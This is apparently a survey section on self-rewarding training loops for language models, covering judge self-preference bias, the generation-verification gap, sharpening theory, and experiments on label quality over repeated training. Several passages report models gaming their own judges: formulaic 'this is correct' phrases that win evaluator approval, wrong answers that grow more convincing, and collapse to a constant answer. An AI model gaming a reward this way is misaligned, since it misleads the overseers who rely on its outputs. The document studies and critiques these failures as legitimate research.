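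Whether larger models are more biased depends on the measure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, subtract the win rate that three outside models give a judge's answers from the win rate the judge gives them. By this measure, bias fell from 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B to 2.1 points for the 14B version. Wei-Lin Chen's team found that stronger models were more likely to favour their own wrong answers. A formula from Roytburg and colleagues shows how both results can hold:

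$$\text{bias} = (1-a)\,h - a\,(1-\ell)$$

Let $a$ be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better. The judge chooses its own answer with probability $\ell$ when it is better and $h$ when it is worse. Its overall bias is the share of comparisons in which it chooses its own answer, minus $a$. A strong model with $a = 0.9$, $h = 0.8$ and $\ell = 0.95$ has an overall bias of 3.5 points, while a weak model with $a = 0.4$, $h = 0.6$ and $\ell = 0.8$ has a bias of 28 points. The strong model is more likely to choose its own answer when that answer is worse, but its overall bias is smaller because its answer is worse in only 10% of comparisons, compared with 60% for the weak model.

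Chae and colleagues removed writing style from the comparison by having each of ten models pick 20 story elements from the same list of 200. The models then rated the selections, including their own, with the source hidden. After controlling for selection quality and judge strictness, and excluding the two judges that barely distinguished between items, the researchers found an overall preference for a judge's own selections of 0.003 points on a seven-point scale. The experiment contained no model-written text, so it could not test whether judges prefer familiar writing.

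The judges rated selections higher when told they had made them. Selections labeled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9 and those labeled as another model's about 4.5, whether or not the label was true. A grading prompt should therefore not identify the policy as the author of an answer, particularly if the loop compares the policy's answers with another model's.

In the usual self-rewarding loop, the policy generates both answers in a pair, so a fixed bonus for its own writing would raise both scores equally and leave the label unchanged. Familiarity could still bias the label, because the policy assigns higher probability to some of its answers than to others. If the judge scores the more probable answers higher, training will make them even more probable, whether or not they are better. The experiments on self-preference mostly compare different models' answers, so they don't measure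 the size of this effect.

### Growing overconfidence in revised answers

A model that repeatedly revises its work can also overrate it. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six models translate sentences from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English. Each model criticised and revised its translation, keeping the new version only if the model scored it higher than the old one. The process ran for ten rounds without changing the models' parameters.

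In one example, a speaker describes mice that have been cured of diabetes, but GPT-4's translation says they have developed it. Over two revisions, GPT-4's score for its own translation rose from −11 to −10 and then to 0, the score for a perfect translation. The error remained in all three versions, and the human scores were −11, −12 and −11.

Xu and colleagues measured bias as the difference between a model's score and the true score, on a scale where the worst translation gets −25. One graduate student rated 50 Yoruba translations from each of three models before and after the ten rounds. GPT-4's bias grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, but the quality of their translations did not measurably improve. An automatic comparison with reference translations showed the same overall pattern, which is useful support because the human test was so small.

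The rule for accepting revisions may explain some of the growth. If scores contain random errors, keeping only versions whose scores rise tends to favor overrated ones. The same happens when a loop uses the highest-scoring of several samples as the chosen answer, so a judge that is unbiased on average can still overrate the answers it selects.

### The generation-verification gap

Self-labelling can help only if a model is better at selecting good answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this advantage with the generation-verification gap. If $f$ is the generator and $g$ the verifier, the gap is

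$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f),$$

where $J$ is average quality, $\hat u_g$ is the verifier's score, and $w$ gives higher-scoring answers more weight. In the simplest case, $w$ keeps answers above a threshold and discards the rest. The gap is then the accuracy of the answers the model keeps minus the accuracy of all its answers. In self-labelling, $f$ and $g$ are the same model.

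Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 answers right. As a verifier, it accepts 80 percent of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones. It keeps 32 correct and 30 wrong answers, so the kept answers are 51.6 percent accurate, a gap of 11.6 points over the original 40 percent. If it accepted correct and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero, however confident its verdicts were.

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from base models, which had not yet been fine-tuned to follow instructions. The table shows some results for Qwen-2.

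| Task and model | Accuracy of all answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, 7B | 29.1% | +0.8 points |
| Factual questions, 72B | 41.5% | +0.3 points |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku, 7B | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku, 72B | 8.8% | +17.0 points |

On factual questions, checking an answer requires the same knowledge as giving it, so a model has little to gain by judging its own answers. A finished Sudoku is easier to check than to solve, because the checker only has to apply the rules to each row, column and block. But of the models tested, only the largest could use this advantage. Smaller models apparently could not follow the rules well enough to check a grid.

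On mathematics, the smallest models had gaps near or below zero. Larger models did better when they wrote out their reasoning before scoring, and the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew with pre-training compute. These were 2024 models, so the sizes at which the gap appears may have changed.

The scoring method also matters. Song and colleagues found little correlation between the scores from different methods, such as the probability of "Correct" and a written score out of 10. Keeping only answers that passed under several methods often widened the gap. For Qwen-2 72B in one test, each method alone gave a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and requiring answers to pass under all three raised it to 3.7. Low agreement between methods can be useful if each catches errors that the others miss.

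### Judging other models' answers and one's own

A judge may do well on a benchmark of other models' answers and still label its own samples badly, partly because a model uses the same knowledge to write and to judge. If it solves a problem wrongly because it misunderstands a rule, it is likely to make the same mistake when it grades the solution. It may still be very accurate when it grades another model's answer to a problem it can solve.

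Average accuracy can hide the difference. Suppose a strong model's own answer is correct in 90 percent of comparisons, and the model picks it in 95 percent of those. In the other 10 percent, its own answer is wrong, and it picks the correct one only 14 percent of the time, about the most that the 86 percent figure from Wei-Lin Chen's team allows. Its overall accuracy is 86.9 percent, but it is wrong in 86 percent of the comparisons that could correct its mistakes.

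Comparisons also vary in difficulty. When Song and colleagues kept the verifier the same and made the generator stronger, the gap shrank because the remaining errors were harder to detect. Samples from one model can be hard to tell apart because they may share a mistake. Benchmarks that pair a good answer with an obviously worse one test an easier skill.

A more relevant test checks the labels on pairs from the current policy against something outside that policy. In mathematics and code, researchers can use reference answers or program tests held back from training. For open-ended answers, they can use people or a stronger model, as Chu and colleagues did in each round of J-Zero, although an outside model may share some of the judge's biases. The test should use new pairs sampled by the same procedure as the training data, because filtering pairs and choosing the highest- and lowest-scored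 answers both affect how often the labels are right.

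## What theory predicts for a repeated self-rewarding loop

A model that trains only on its own output receives no outside information, so it isn't obvious why its answers should improve or what repeating the process should do. Most of the theory studies a simplified loop in which the self-reward is the log-probability the model assigns to its own response. With this reward, researchers can calculate what an ideal round of training would do, but the results apply only partly to loops in which the model judges its responses in writing.

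### Improvement without new information

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) starts from the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory which implies that self-training can't create information the model lacks. The paper suggests that a model may already have knowledge that ordinary sampling rarely brings out. Self-training could then save computation by making this knowledge easier to reach.

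A model can easily calculate the probability of a response it is given, but finding its most probable response can require searching an enormous number of possibilities. Greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, can miss it. Suppose a model begins with "A" 60 percent of the time and with "B" 40 percent. "A" has three equally likely continuations, so each full response has a probability of 0.2. "B" has one continuation with a probability of 0.9, so that full response has a probability of 0.36. Greedy decoding starts with "A" and never finds the most probable response, while sampling finds it 36 percent of the time. If that response is correct, training the model to give it every time raises accuracy without teaching the model anything new.

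Huang and colleagues call this process sharpening. They define it as any shift towards responses with a higher self-reward, but their main theorems use log-probability under the starting model as the self-reward. For nearly all prompts, a sharpened model assigns nearly all its probability to the starting model's most likely response.

In the theorems, the number of samples this takes depends on the coverage coefficient, which is the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of the most likely response. If that response has a probability of 0.01, a model needs 100 samples on average to produce it once. Huang and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and observes their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to this coefficient. Sampling many responses to each prompt and fine-tuning on the most probable one comes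 close to this limit. A variant of DPO with two responses per prompt also works, but its guarantee requires a clear gap in probability between the most likely response and the next.

Huang and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the most likely response is often a good one. They tested this assumption by drawing 50 responses to each prompt and keeping the most probable. This was more accurate than ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task. Compared with greedy decoding, the results were mixed, and accuracy sometimes fell as the number of samples grew. In some of these cases the model was too weak for its probabilities to be informative, and in others the most probable responses were short and left out the reasoning.

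### The ideal update

The best policy under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ is the reference model's distribution multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled. When the reward is the response's log-probability under the current policy, and that policy is also the reference, the update becomes

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log \pi_t(y\mid x)\Big) \;=\; \pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

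Each round raises every probability to the power $1+1/\beta$ and rescales the results to sum to one. With $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities before rescaling. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.5, the right answer 0.4 and another wrong answer 0.1. The squares are 0.25, 0.16 and 0.01, which add up to 0.42, so the first wrong answer's probability rises to $0.25/0.42 \approx 0.595$.

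| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer (wrong) | 0.500 | 0.595 | 0.709 | 0.856 |
| Second answer (right) | 0.400 | 0.381 | 0.290 | 0.144 |
| Third answer (wrong) | 0.100 | 0.024 | 0.001 | under 0.001 |

If the first answer is right and the second wrong, the same calculation raises accuracy from 50 to 85.6 percent. The update never uses the correct answer, so it treats the two cases identically. It also preserves the ranking of the answers, because it raises their probabilities to a power above one. In the ideal loop, a wrong answer that starts as the most probable therefore remains so for any $\beta$ and any number of rounds.

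Recalculating the reward each round makes the process much faster. After $T$ rounds, the total exponent is $(1+1/\beta)^T$, compared with $1+T/\beta$ if the reward had stayed fixed at the starting model's log-probability. For three rounds at $\beta = 1$, the exponent is 8 with recalculation and 4 with a fixed reward. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value Yuan and colleagues used with written scores, the exponents would be 1,331 and 31, and a single ideal round would raise the wrong answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.921. Real training usually stops well short of the ideal update, so the shift should be slower.

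### When sharpening raises accuracy

Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, worked out when sharpening helps. Let $\pi_\alpha$ be the starting policy raised to the power $\alpha$ and rescaled, and let $r^*$ be the true reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[r^*] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\alpha}\big(r^*,\,\log\pi\big).$$

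A small increase in the exponent raises the average true reward if better responses tend to be more probable, and lowers it if they tend to be less probable. When there is only one right answer, accuracy rises as long as that answer's log-probability is above the policy's average log-probability. This condition always holds if the right answer starts as the most probable one.

The right answer in second place meets this condition only briefly. Its log-probability of −0.916 is just above the average of −0.943, so very slight sharpening helps by taking probability from the third answer. Accuracy peaks at about 40.1 percent, then drops below 40 percent before the exponent reaches 1.3. A full round at $\beta = 1$ uses an exponent of 2, which already lowers accuracy, so repeated sharpening can do damage on a question where mild sharpening helps.

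Tomihari and Sato tested the effect on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and an exponent of 4, equivalent to one ideal round at $\beta = 1/3$. Accuracy rose from 50.8 to 71.4 percent. Sampling each token at a lower temperature achieved most of this gain without the full method, reaching 68.3 percent. They also fine-tuned the model on samples from the sharpened distribution, which raised its accuracy under ordinary sampling to 64.3 percent. As a control, they sharpened a model with random weights, and its average self-reward rose but it still got every question wrong.

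He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, looked for the same pattern in individual problems. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems, using the average log-probability per token as the reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. In the other three, the greedy answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. The greedy answer can change because it isn't always the one with the highest reward. In the two cases that improved, the highest-reward sample was usually correct. The paper also proves a similar result for majority labels, assuming the majority answer stays the same during training.

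The power formula treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training on one can change its answers to others. He et al. trained the model on six problems for which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong, using one problem at a time. The model nevertheless began to answer two other problems correctly, which the formula does not account for.

### Guarantees for repeated rounds

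Huang and colleagues analysed a reward that stays fixed. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), Fu, Wang and colleagues studied a loop that recalculates it every round. The current policy $\pi_t$ writes two responses to each prompt, supplies their log-probabilities as rewards and serves as the reference model. Training then minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum\Big(\hat r(x,y) - \hat r(x,y') - \big[\log\pi_t(y\mid x) - \log\pi_t(y'\mid x)\big]\Big)^2,$$

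where $n$ is the number of pairs and $\hat r = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_t)$ is the implicit reward. Unlike ordinary DPO, this version also fits the size of the difference in reward.

The paper uses $\beta$ in two incompatible ways. Its main objective multiplies the KL penalty by $1/\beta$, which would give an exponent of $1+\beta$. Its loss and the version of the objective in its proof both give $1+1/\beta$. The difference is large because the main theorem requires $\beta$ to be at most around $1/\sqrt n$. With 10,000 pairs and $\beta = 0.01$, the loss gives an exponent of 101, while the main objective gives 1.01, which would barely change the policy. The theorem makes sense only with the convention used in the loss and the proof.

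#### The condition number and the single-round limit

Fu and colleagues track the policy condition number,

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\mid x)}\right],$$

where $y_t^*(x)$ is the current policy's most likely response. This is the coverage coefficient, recalculated for each round's policy. It equals 1 when the policy is certain of its response to every prompt, and it grows as probability spreads over more responses. Long responses can make it very large. If the most likely response has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, $\kappa$ is about 38,000.

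Their first theorem is a lower bound on how often a single round fails. Failure means that the new policy gives its most likely response a probability of at most one half, in which case greedy decoding may not find that response. For some difficult problems, the share of prompts on which this happens is at least of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\,\log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training can choose from. Four times as many samples halve the bound, and a less certain starting model raises it.

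Under this definition, an algorithm could always avoid failure by training the model to answer "yes" to everything with complete certainty. The bound therefore can't apply to every algorithm, although the theorem claims it does. The corresponding theorem by Huang and colleagues avoids this problem because its definition of failure depends on whether the new policy favours the *starting* model's most likely response.

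#### The bound for several rounds

The main theorem gives an upper bound after $T$ rounds. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the final policy gives its most likely response a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt n}\Big[\sqrt{1/c} + \sqrt{\kappa_0\,q^{\,T-1}}\,\Big], \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{nc}}.$$

The bound has a factor of $1/\sqrt n$, so using four times as many pairs per round halves it. The second term depends on the starting model through $\kappa_0$ and shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeating the loop overcomes a poor starting model.

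The theorem needs three assumptions:

- Realizability means that the set of policies training can choose from includes the ideal update.
- Minimum confidence, $c$, is a lower limit on the probability of the most likely response, for every prompt and every round.
- The margin, $\gamma$, is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely response and the next, again for every prompt and round. It must be above zero.

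Realizability is a common assumption in learning theory, but a large network trained for a limited time may not reach the ideal update. The minimum-confidence assumption is hard to meet for long responses, because each one usually has a tiny probability. The margin can also be small. It starts at $\log(0.5/0.4) = 0.22$ in the three-answer example, and it would be even smaller for a prompt with two almost equally likely responses, making the bound much weaker. Fu and colleagues also derive a version for linear softmax models, a simple class in which a weighted sum of features determines each response's probability. They acknowledge that extending the guarantees to full transformers, the networks behind modern language models, is still an open problem.

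### What the theorem supports

The bound depends on how much probability the policy assigns to its most likely response, not on the true reward or on which answer is correct. In the three-answer example, the condition number falls from 2 to 1.68, 1.41 and 1.17 over three rounds, which is the stabilisation that Fu and colleagues describe, while the probability of the right answer falls from 0.4 to 0.144. The condition number would fall by the same amount if the most likely answer were right, so a policy can converge to internal consistency without converging to the truth.

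Fu and colleagues partly acknowledge this, writing that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference" but make the model consistent so that it can learn efficiently later. But the later rounds use the same reward, so the theorem doesn't connect them to the truth either. In the ideal loop, the model becomes more certain of the answer it already favored at the start.

Even the claim about fading uncertainty is weaker than it looks, because extra rounds can at most halve the bound. The definition of $c$ covers every round, including the start, so the starting model gives its most likely response a probability of at least $c$ on every prompt, and $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$. The second term in the brackets is therefore never larger than the first, and the bracket lies between $1/\sqrt c$ and $2/\sqrt c$.

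The paper's estimate of how many rounds it takes to remove the starting model's influence has the same problem. It is proportional to $\log(c\kappa_0)$, which is zero or negative when $\kappa_0 \le 1/c$, so by this measure the influence is negligible from the start. A poor starting model still matters because it forces $c$ to be small, which weakens the first term, and more rounds don't reduce that term.

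The proof also describes a rising condition number as a sign that the model is becoming narrow and overconfident, but by the paper's definition, the number falls as confidence grows. A guarantee that it stays low therefore can't rule out overconfidence, because a model that gives one wrong answer with certainty has the lowest possible value.

### Log-probability in place of a written judgement

Fu and colleagues defend log-probability as a measure of the model's own assessment of a response, noting that earlier work uses it the same way. They also cite a 2025 paper by Du and colleagues in which such rewards could outperform trained reward models on reasoning tasks. The simple reward lets them study the loop's stability separately from the design of a judge. These are reasonable grounds for starting with log-probability, but a reward can work well on some tasks and still rank responses differently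 from a written judgement.

To the extent that a judge favours familiar text, as most of the open models tested by Wataoka and colleagues did, its scores should have a similar sharpening effect.

However, a written judgement can also rank a less likely response first, which log-probability can't do. Suppose a judge in the three-answer example gives the right answer a reward of 1 and the others 0. One ideal round at $\beta = 1$ multiplies the right answer's probability by $e$ and then rescales, which raises it from 0.4 to 0.644. With log-probability as the reward, it falls to 0.381. If the judge makes the same mistake as the policy and rewards the most likely answer, which is wrong, that answer's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.731. The outcome therefore depends on the judge's accuracy, which the theorem doesn't account for.

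A reward based on a response's total log-probability favours short answers, because each extra token lowers the total, whereas written judges tend to favour long ones. He and colleagues saw answers shrink when they trained on the log-probability reward. Averaging it over tokens removes the direct penalty on length, but encouraged repetition in their experiments.

Huang and colleagues note that written judgements fit their general definition of sharpening, with the judge's score as the self-reward, but leave analysis of such rewards to future work. The study by He and colleagues excludes general self-rewarding methods. Fu and colleagues apply their theory to these methods and cite Yuan and colleagues' experiments as an example of the early gains and later plateau it predicts. But the win rate in those experiments rose almost as much in the second and final DPO round as in the first, so they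 show no clear plateau. The experiments also used written scores and human-filtered judging examples, neither of which appears in the theorem.

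## What happens to label quality in repeated training

In theory, the outcome of a self-rewarding loop depends on how accurate its judge is, which only experiments can measure. The most useful experiments track both the reward from the model's own labels and the model's accuracy on a check not used in training, and they do so as training proceeds. A reward that keeps rising while accuracy stalls or falls is a sign of reward hacking.

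### Meta-evaluation: early gains, then collapse

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, followed a self-judging model from its first gains to its collapse. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K with a variant of GRPO. The model wrote six solutions to each problem, then answered the question "Is the answer correct?" about each one. Rentschler and Roberts call this a meta-question because the same wording works for every problem. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to "Yes". The evaluator always used the generator's latest parameters.

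Accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent. Across six runs, it stayed close to that of a model trained the same way on the true answers. Some of the rise may have come from the model learning to finish its solutions and put its answers in the required box.

Rentschler and Roberts then continued training well after accuracy had levelled off. The reward kept rising, but accuracy fell sharply. The evaluator still output "Yes" for solutions that had become formulaic, with empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or the final answer repeated many times.

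The researchers added more evaluators, averaging the rewards from the model and frozen copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the model found phrases that most of the evaluators accepted.

Giving the evaluator a few correct answers helped much more. In another run, it saw the correct answers for 10 percent of the training problems, and accuracy stayed stable throughout the extended training. With 1 percent, accuracy declined only slightly.

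Rentschler and Roberts think the known answers anchor the evaluator's standard of correctness. The form of the reward may also help explain why so few known answers were enough. The generator has no information about which solutions the evaluator will check against a known answer, so empty phrases that work on most problems will sometimes fail, and the logarithm in the reward penalizes those failures heavily. If the evaluator has no answer to check against and gives two wrong solutions "Yes" probabilities of 0.99 and 0.95, their rewards differ by only 0.04. If it has the answer and gives a right solution 0.99 and a wrong one 0.001, the rewards differ by 6.9. Ordinary GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, which would shrink this contrast. Rentschler and Roberts left that step out, so one percent might not be enough in other systems.

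### Zhou: wrong answers that convince the judge

Iterative DPO can fail similarly, and sooner. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on GSM8K with labels from the model's own judgements. Each round used 128 questions with four answers each. The model scored its answers without seeing the correct one, and each preference pair matched an answer it accepted with one it rejected. Training ran for two rounds of up to 96 DPO steps each, with three random seeds.

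On the 1,319 test questions, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 71.6 to 93.8 percent over training, while accuracy went from 20.9 to 20.2 percent. The gap between acceptance and accuracy was already there at the first check after training began. In a longer, five-round experiment, the acceptance rate stayed near 90 percent and accuracy remained about the same.

Zhou also reports how often the judge accepted right and wrong answers, so we can estimate the quality of the labels. The figures below come from one of the three runs, and the last two rows are calculated from the other rows.

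| Test answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that the judge accepted | 96% | 96–97% |
| Wrong answers that the judge accepted | 65% | 91% |
| Accuracy of all answers | 21% | 20% |
| Accuracy of accepted answers | 28% | 21% |
| Advantage of accepted answers | 7 points | 1 point |

The last row shows the generation-verification gap. At the start, the answers the judge accepted were somewhat better than average. After training, they were hardly better than a random selection, so the model would have learned almost nothing about correctness from another round of this judge's labels.

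#### Whether the judge or the answers changed

The judge and the policy shared parameters, so the judge might have become more lenient. To test this, Zhou had a frozen copy of the original model score the new answers to 128 questions. The copy's rate of accepting wrong answers still rose from 65 to 89 percent, so the answers themselves had become more convincing.

Other models also accepted wrong answers more often after training. Gemma-3-12B's acceptance rate for them rose from 76 to 92 percent, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 48 to 57 percent. Even when Qwen, Llama and Gemma all had to approve an answer, 55 percent of the wrong ones passed in one run, and an average of 65 percent passed across the three runs. The wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter after training, so length bias does not explain the result.

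In a control run, Zhou used the same DPO procedure but rewarded answers that matched the correct one. The judge's acceptance rate barely changed, and accuracy rose by about 3 points. The false rise in acceptance therefore came from the judge's labels, not from DPO. But the small accuracy gain also shows that this set-up gave the model little chance to improve, even with perfect labels.

#### How far the result applies

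Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by turning off the model's reasoning mode and requiring a short format that listed the final answer before the working. When the model could reason at length, it started at 83.6 percent accuracy, and after training the acceptance rate exceeded accuracy by only 8.6 points, in a single run. This gap cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so this kind of failure is more limited in a model that makes few mistakes.

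The judge was similarly limited. Its required reply put the score before the explanation, so it may often have scored an answer without solving the problem. When told to solve the problem first, it still accepted 71.9 percent of wrong answers. It accepted 1.2 percent when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one being judged. The model could solve these problems but had not been using that ability when judging.

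Zhou also used a stricter version of this check as the training reward. The judge solved each problem without seeing the candidate answer, then accepted the candidate only if it matched the judge's own answer. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers during training. Accuracy stayed flat, which is unsurprising given that even true labels produced only a small gain. This method requires a judge that can solve the problem. In a programming test, a 1.7-billion-parameter judge became less reliable when it had to commit to a solution first.

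That programming test did not suppress reasoning or involve any training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each problem, and Zhou selected a program that the judge liked. With more programs to choose from, the gap between the judge's approval and the true pass rate grew from 20 to 59 points, while the pass rate of the selected programs rose only from 27 to 29 percent. Most DPO loops also pick the highest-scoring of several samples as the chosen response.

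The failure doesn't happen in every run. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. Accuracy stayed close to 24 percent in all five. A single run could therefore have made the loop look safe.

### Majority labels over a thousand steps

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when training on majority labels continues for a long time. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition-style problems. At each step, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 16 problems, and a majority vote set the rewards, as in TTRL. The algorithm was similar to GRPO and made one update before sampling again.

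For the first few hundred steps, accuracy on three competition benchmarks rose about as fast as it did with true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at roughly twice the starting model's accuracy, and then collapsed. The reward and the KL divergence from the starting model jumped as accuracy collapsed. Training on the true answers continued to improve accuracy slowly.

By step 1,200, the model answered every problem with incoherent text followed by a boxed "1". This maximizes a majority reward, because when every sample gives the same answer, every sample matches the majority. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* proves that, for a single question, a majority reward drives the probability of the most likely answer toward 1, whether or not that answer is right. The proof doesn't predict that the model will give the same answer to every question. The model could learn to do so because the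 same parameters produce all its answers.

#### What prevented the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues repeated the training with majority labels that the original model produced before training. Many of these labels must also have been wrong, yet training stayed stable and reached similar accuracy. With fixed labels, answering "1" to everything earns a reward only on problems whose stored label is 1. The collapse therefore depended on recalculating the labels from the changing policy.

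This result also raises doubts about the benefits of updating the labels. Zuo and colleagues attributed part of TTRL's improvement to labels that get better as the model does, but fixed labels did about as well as updated ones in the experiment by Shafayat and colleagues.

Whether training collapsed also depended on how difficult the problems were. The researchers trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, chosen either by the original model's accuracy or by how strongly its samples agreed. With either selection method, training did not collapse in three passes through the data. The reward soon reached about 0.9, which left little to gain from a shortcut. On the easier MATH training set, collapse appeared only after more than two passes, or about 1,500 steps. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on the full DAPO set but not on the easiest third.

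#### Other models and rewards

Later experiments suggest that these failures are common, though they take different forms. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, all but one of the models tested eventually failed whether trained with majority rewards or with self-certainty, a reward for concentrating probability on fewer next tokens. The exception, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, remained stable on MATH with majority rewards but collapsed after about 200 steps with self-certainty.

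*Co-rewarding* (2025) compared models before and after they collapsed on mathematics. Models trained to be more certain also got worse at programming and general knowledge. Models trained on majority labels did about as well on these other tasks as before, perhaps because they had learned to give a wrong but consistent final answer while their reasoning stayed largely intact. The model that Shafayat and colleagues trained with a majority reward lost its reasoning as well, so this reward can damage the final answers alone or the reasoning too.

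### Four causes of decline

Several different problems in these experiments can appear as a fall in accuracy. The table gives typical signs of each and a test that helps identify it.

| Cause | Training reward | Accuracy | Useful test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy exploits the judge's errors | Rises | Stalls or falls | Score old and new answers with the same frozen judge |
| The judge changes with the policy | Rises | Stalls or falls | Repeat the run with a frozen judge or fixed labels |
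| The candidates become too similar | Levels off | Levels off, sometimes falls | Count how many prompts still give useful pairs |
| The optimiser becomes unstable | Often falls | Falls | Repeat the run with accurate rewards |

#### Exploitation and drift

Freezing a judge keeps it from drifting, but a policy can still learn to exploit its weaknesses. In the meta-evaluation experiments, accuracy also peaked and then declined with frozen SmolLM3 and Gemma evaluators. Kenton and colleagues saw accuracy fall with a frozen judge working alone.

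Drift can also make a judge's scores misleading even when the answers don't change. In Meta-Rewarding, for example, the judge gave higher scores to one fixed set of answers as training went on. If it had scored new answers each round, the same shift would have looked like better answers.

Drift is most dangerous when the policy can directly change its own labels, as it can with a majority vote. The evidence is less clear for written judgements. Rentschler and Roberts found little difference between a frozen copy of the evaluator and one that changed with the generator. Zhou used a frozen judge and found that exploitation alone could explain most of the rise in accepted errors. Neither result rules out drift over a longer period.

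#### Loss of variety

A loop can also run out of useful comparisons while its labels are still accurate. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability $p$ and writes eight answers. They include at least one right and one wrong answer with probability

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8.$$

This is 98 percent at $p = 0.6$, 34 percent at 0.95, and only 8 percent at 0.99. The drop is harmless when the model has learned the right answer, but the formula gives the same result if $p$ is the probability of a wrong answer. A model that gives the same wrong answer 99 percent of the time will rarely produce the correct one, so even a perfect judge will rarely be able to choose it for training.

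This kind of decline is usually gradual, like the plateau that Subramaniam and colleagues found when they repeatedly trained a single model on debates. For open-ended tasks, the gap between chosen and rejected answers can also shrink gradually.

#### Collapse with an accurate reward

*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* shows why researchers need to rule out the optimiser before they blame the labels. Lin (2026), at Meta, trained Qwen2.5-7B on programming problems and rewarded programs that passed their tests, so the model did not judge its own work. In one 200-step run with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, the pass rate rose from 25 to 81 percent in the first 50 steps and fell almost to zero by the end. Reward hacking would have raised the reward, but the reward fell along with the pass rate.

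The pattern recurred in shorter runs with several seeds and two model sizes. A penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't prevent it. After a chain of ten 20-step runs, GRPO ended at 20.7 percent and REINFORCE at 11.8 percent, but both lost about 17 points between the peak and the end of a typical run.

This evidence deserves little weight. Several of the paper's references have placeholders instead of authors' names, and the most dramatic result comes from one run. In one comparison, all nine starting scores are multiples of one sixteenth after rounding, which suggests very small samples. Lin thinks the model lost variety as it settled on a few brittle patterns, but did not measure variety during these runs. The cause could be the loss of variety, unstable updates or both.

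Even so, the result shows why researchers should repeat a collapsed self-labelled run with accurate labels and the same training settings. Zhou and Shafayat and colleagues both did this, and neither control run collapsed, so the labels probably caused the collapses in their experiments. In the meta-evaluation experiments, the run with 10 percent known answers is a similar control, since it used the same optimiser and remained stable.

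### What two to four rounds can show

Most iterative DPO studies stop after a few rounds, while the reinforcement learning runs that collapsed often lasted hundreds of steps. The table compares the lengths and outcomes of some of them.

| Experiment | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding (Yuan and colleagues) | 2 DPO rounds | Win rate rose throughout |
| Meta-Rewarding | 4 DPO rounds | Win rate rose throughout |
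| DICE | 3 DPO rounds | Win rate fell in the third |
| Debate labels (MACA) | 3 DPO rounds | Accuracy levelled off after the first |
| Self-judging (Zhou) | 2 DPO rounds, 5 in a longer run | Judge's approval rose, accuracy stayed flat |
| J-Zero | 10 rounds, 150 steps | Scores rose throughout |
| Majority reward on DAPO (Shafayat and colleagues) | 1,200 steps | Accuracy peaked at 400–600 steps, then collapsed |

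Rounds and steps aren't directly comparable because a round is much longer. Meta-Rewarding used 20,000 prompts over four rounds, while the majority-reward run had used only 6,400 to 9,600 when its accuracy peaked. The DPO experiment was therefore longer in prompts, but it produced new labels only four times, whereas the majority-reward run did so at every step. Four rounds give the danger few chances to build up if it comes from feedback between the policy and its labels, but a single round can be enough if it comes from training too hard against one set of flawed labels, as Zhou's experiment shows.

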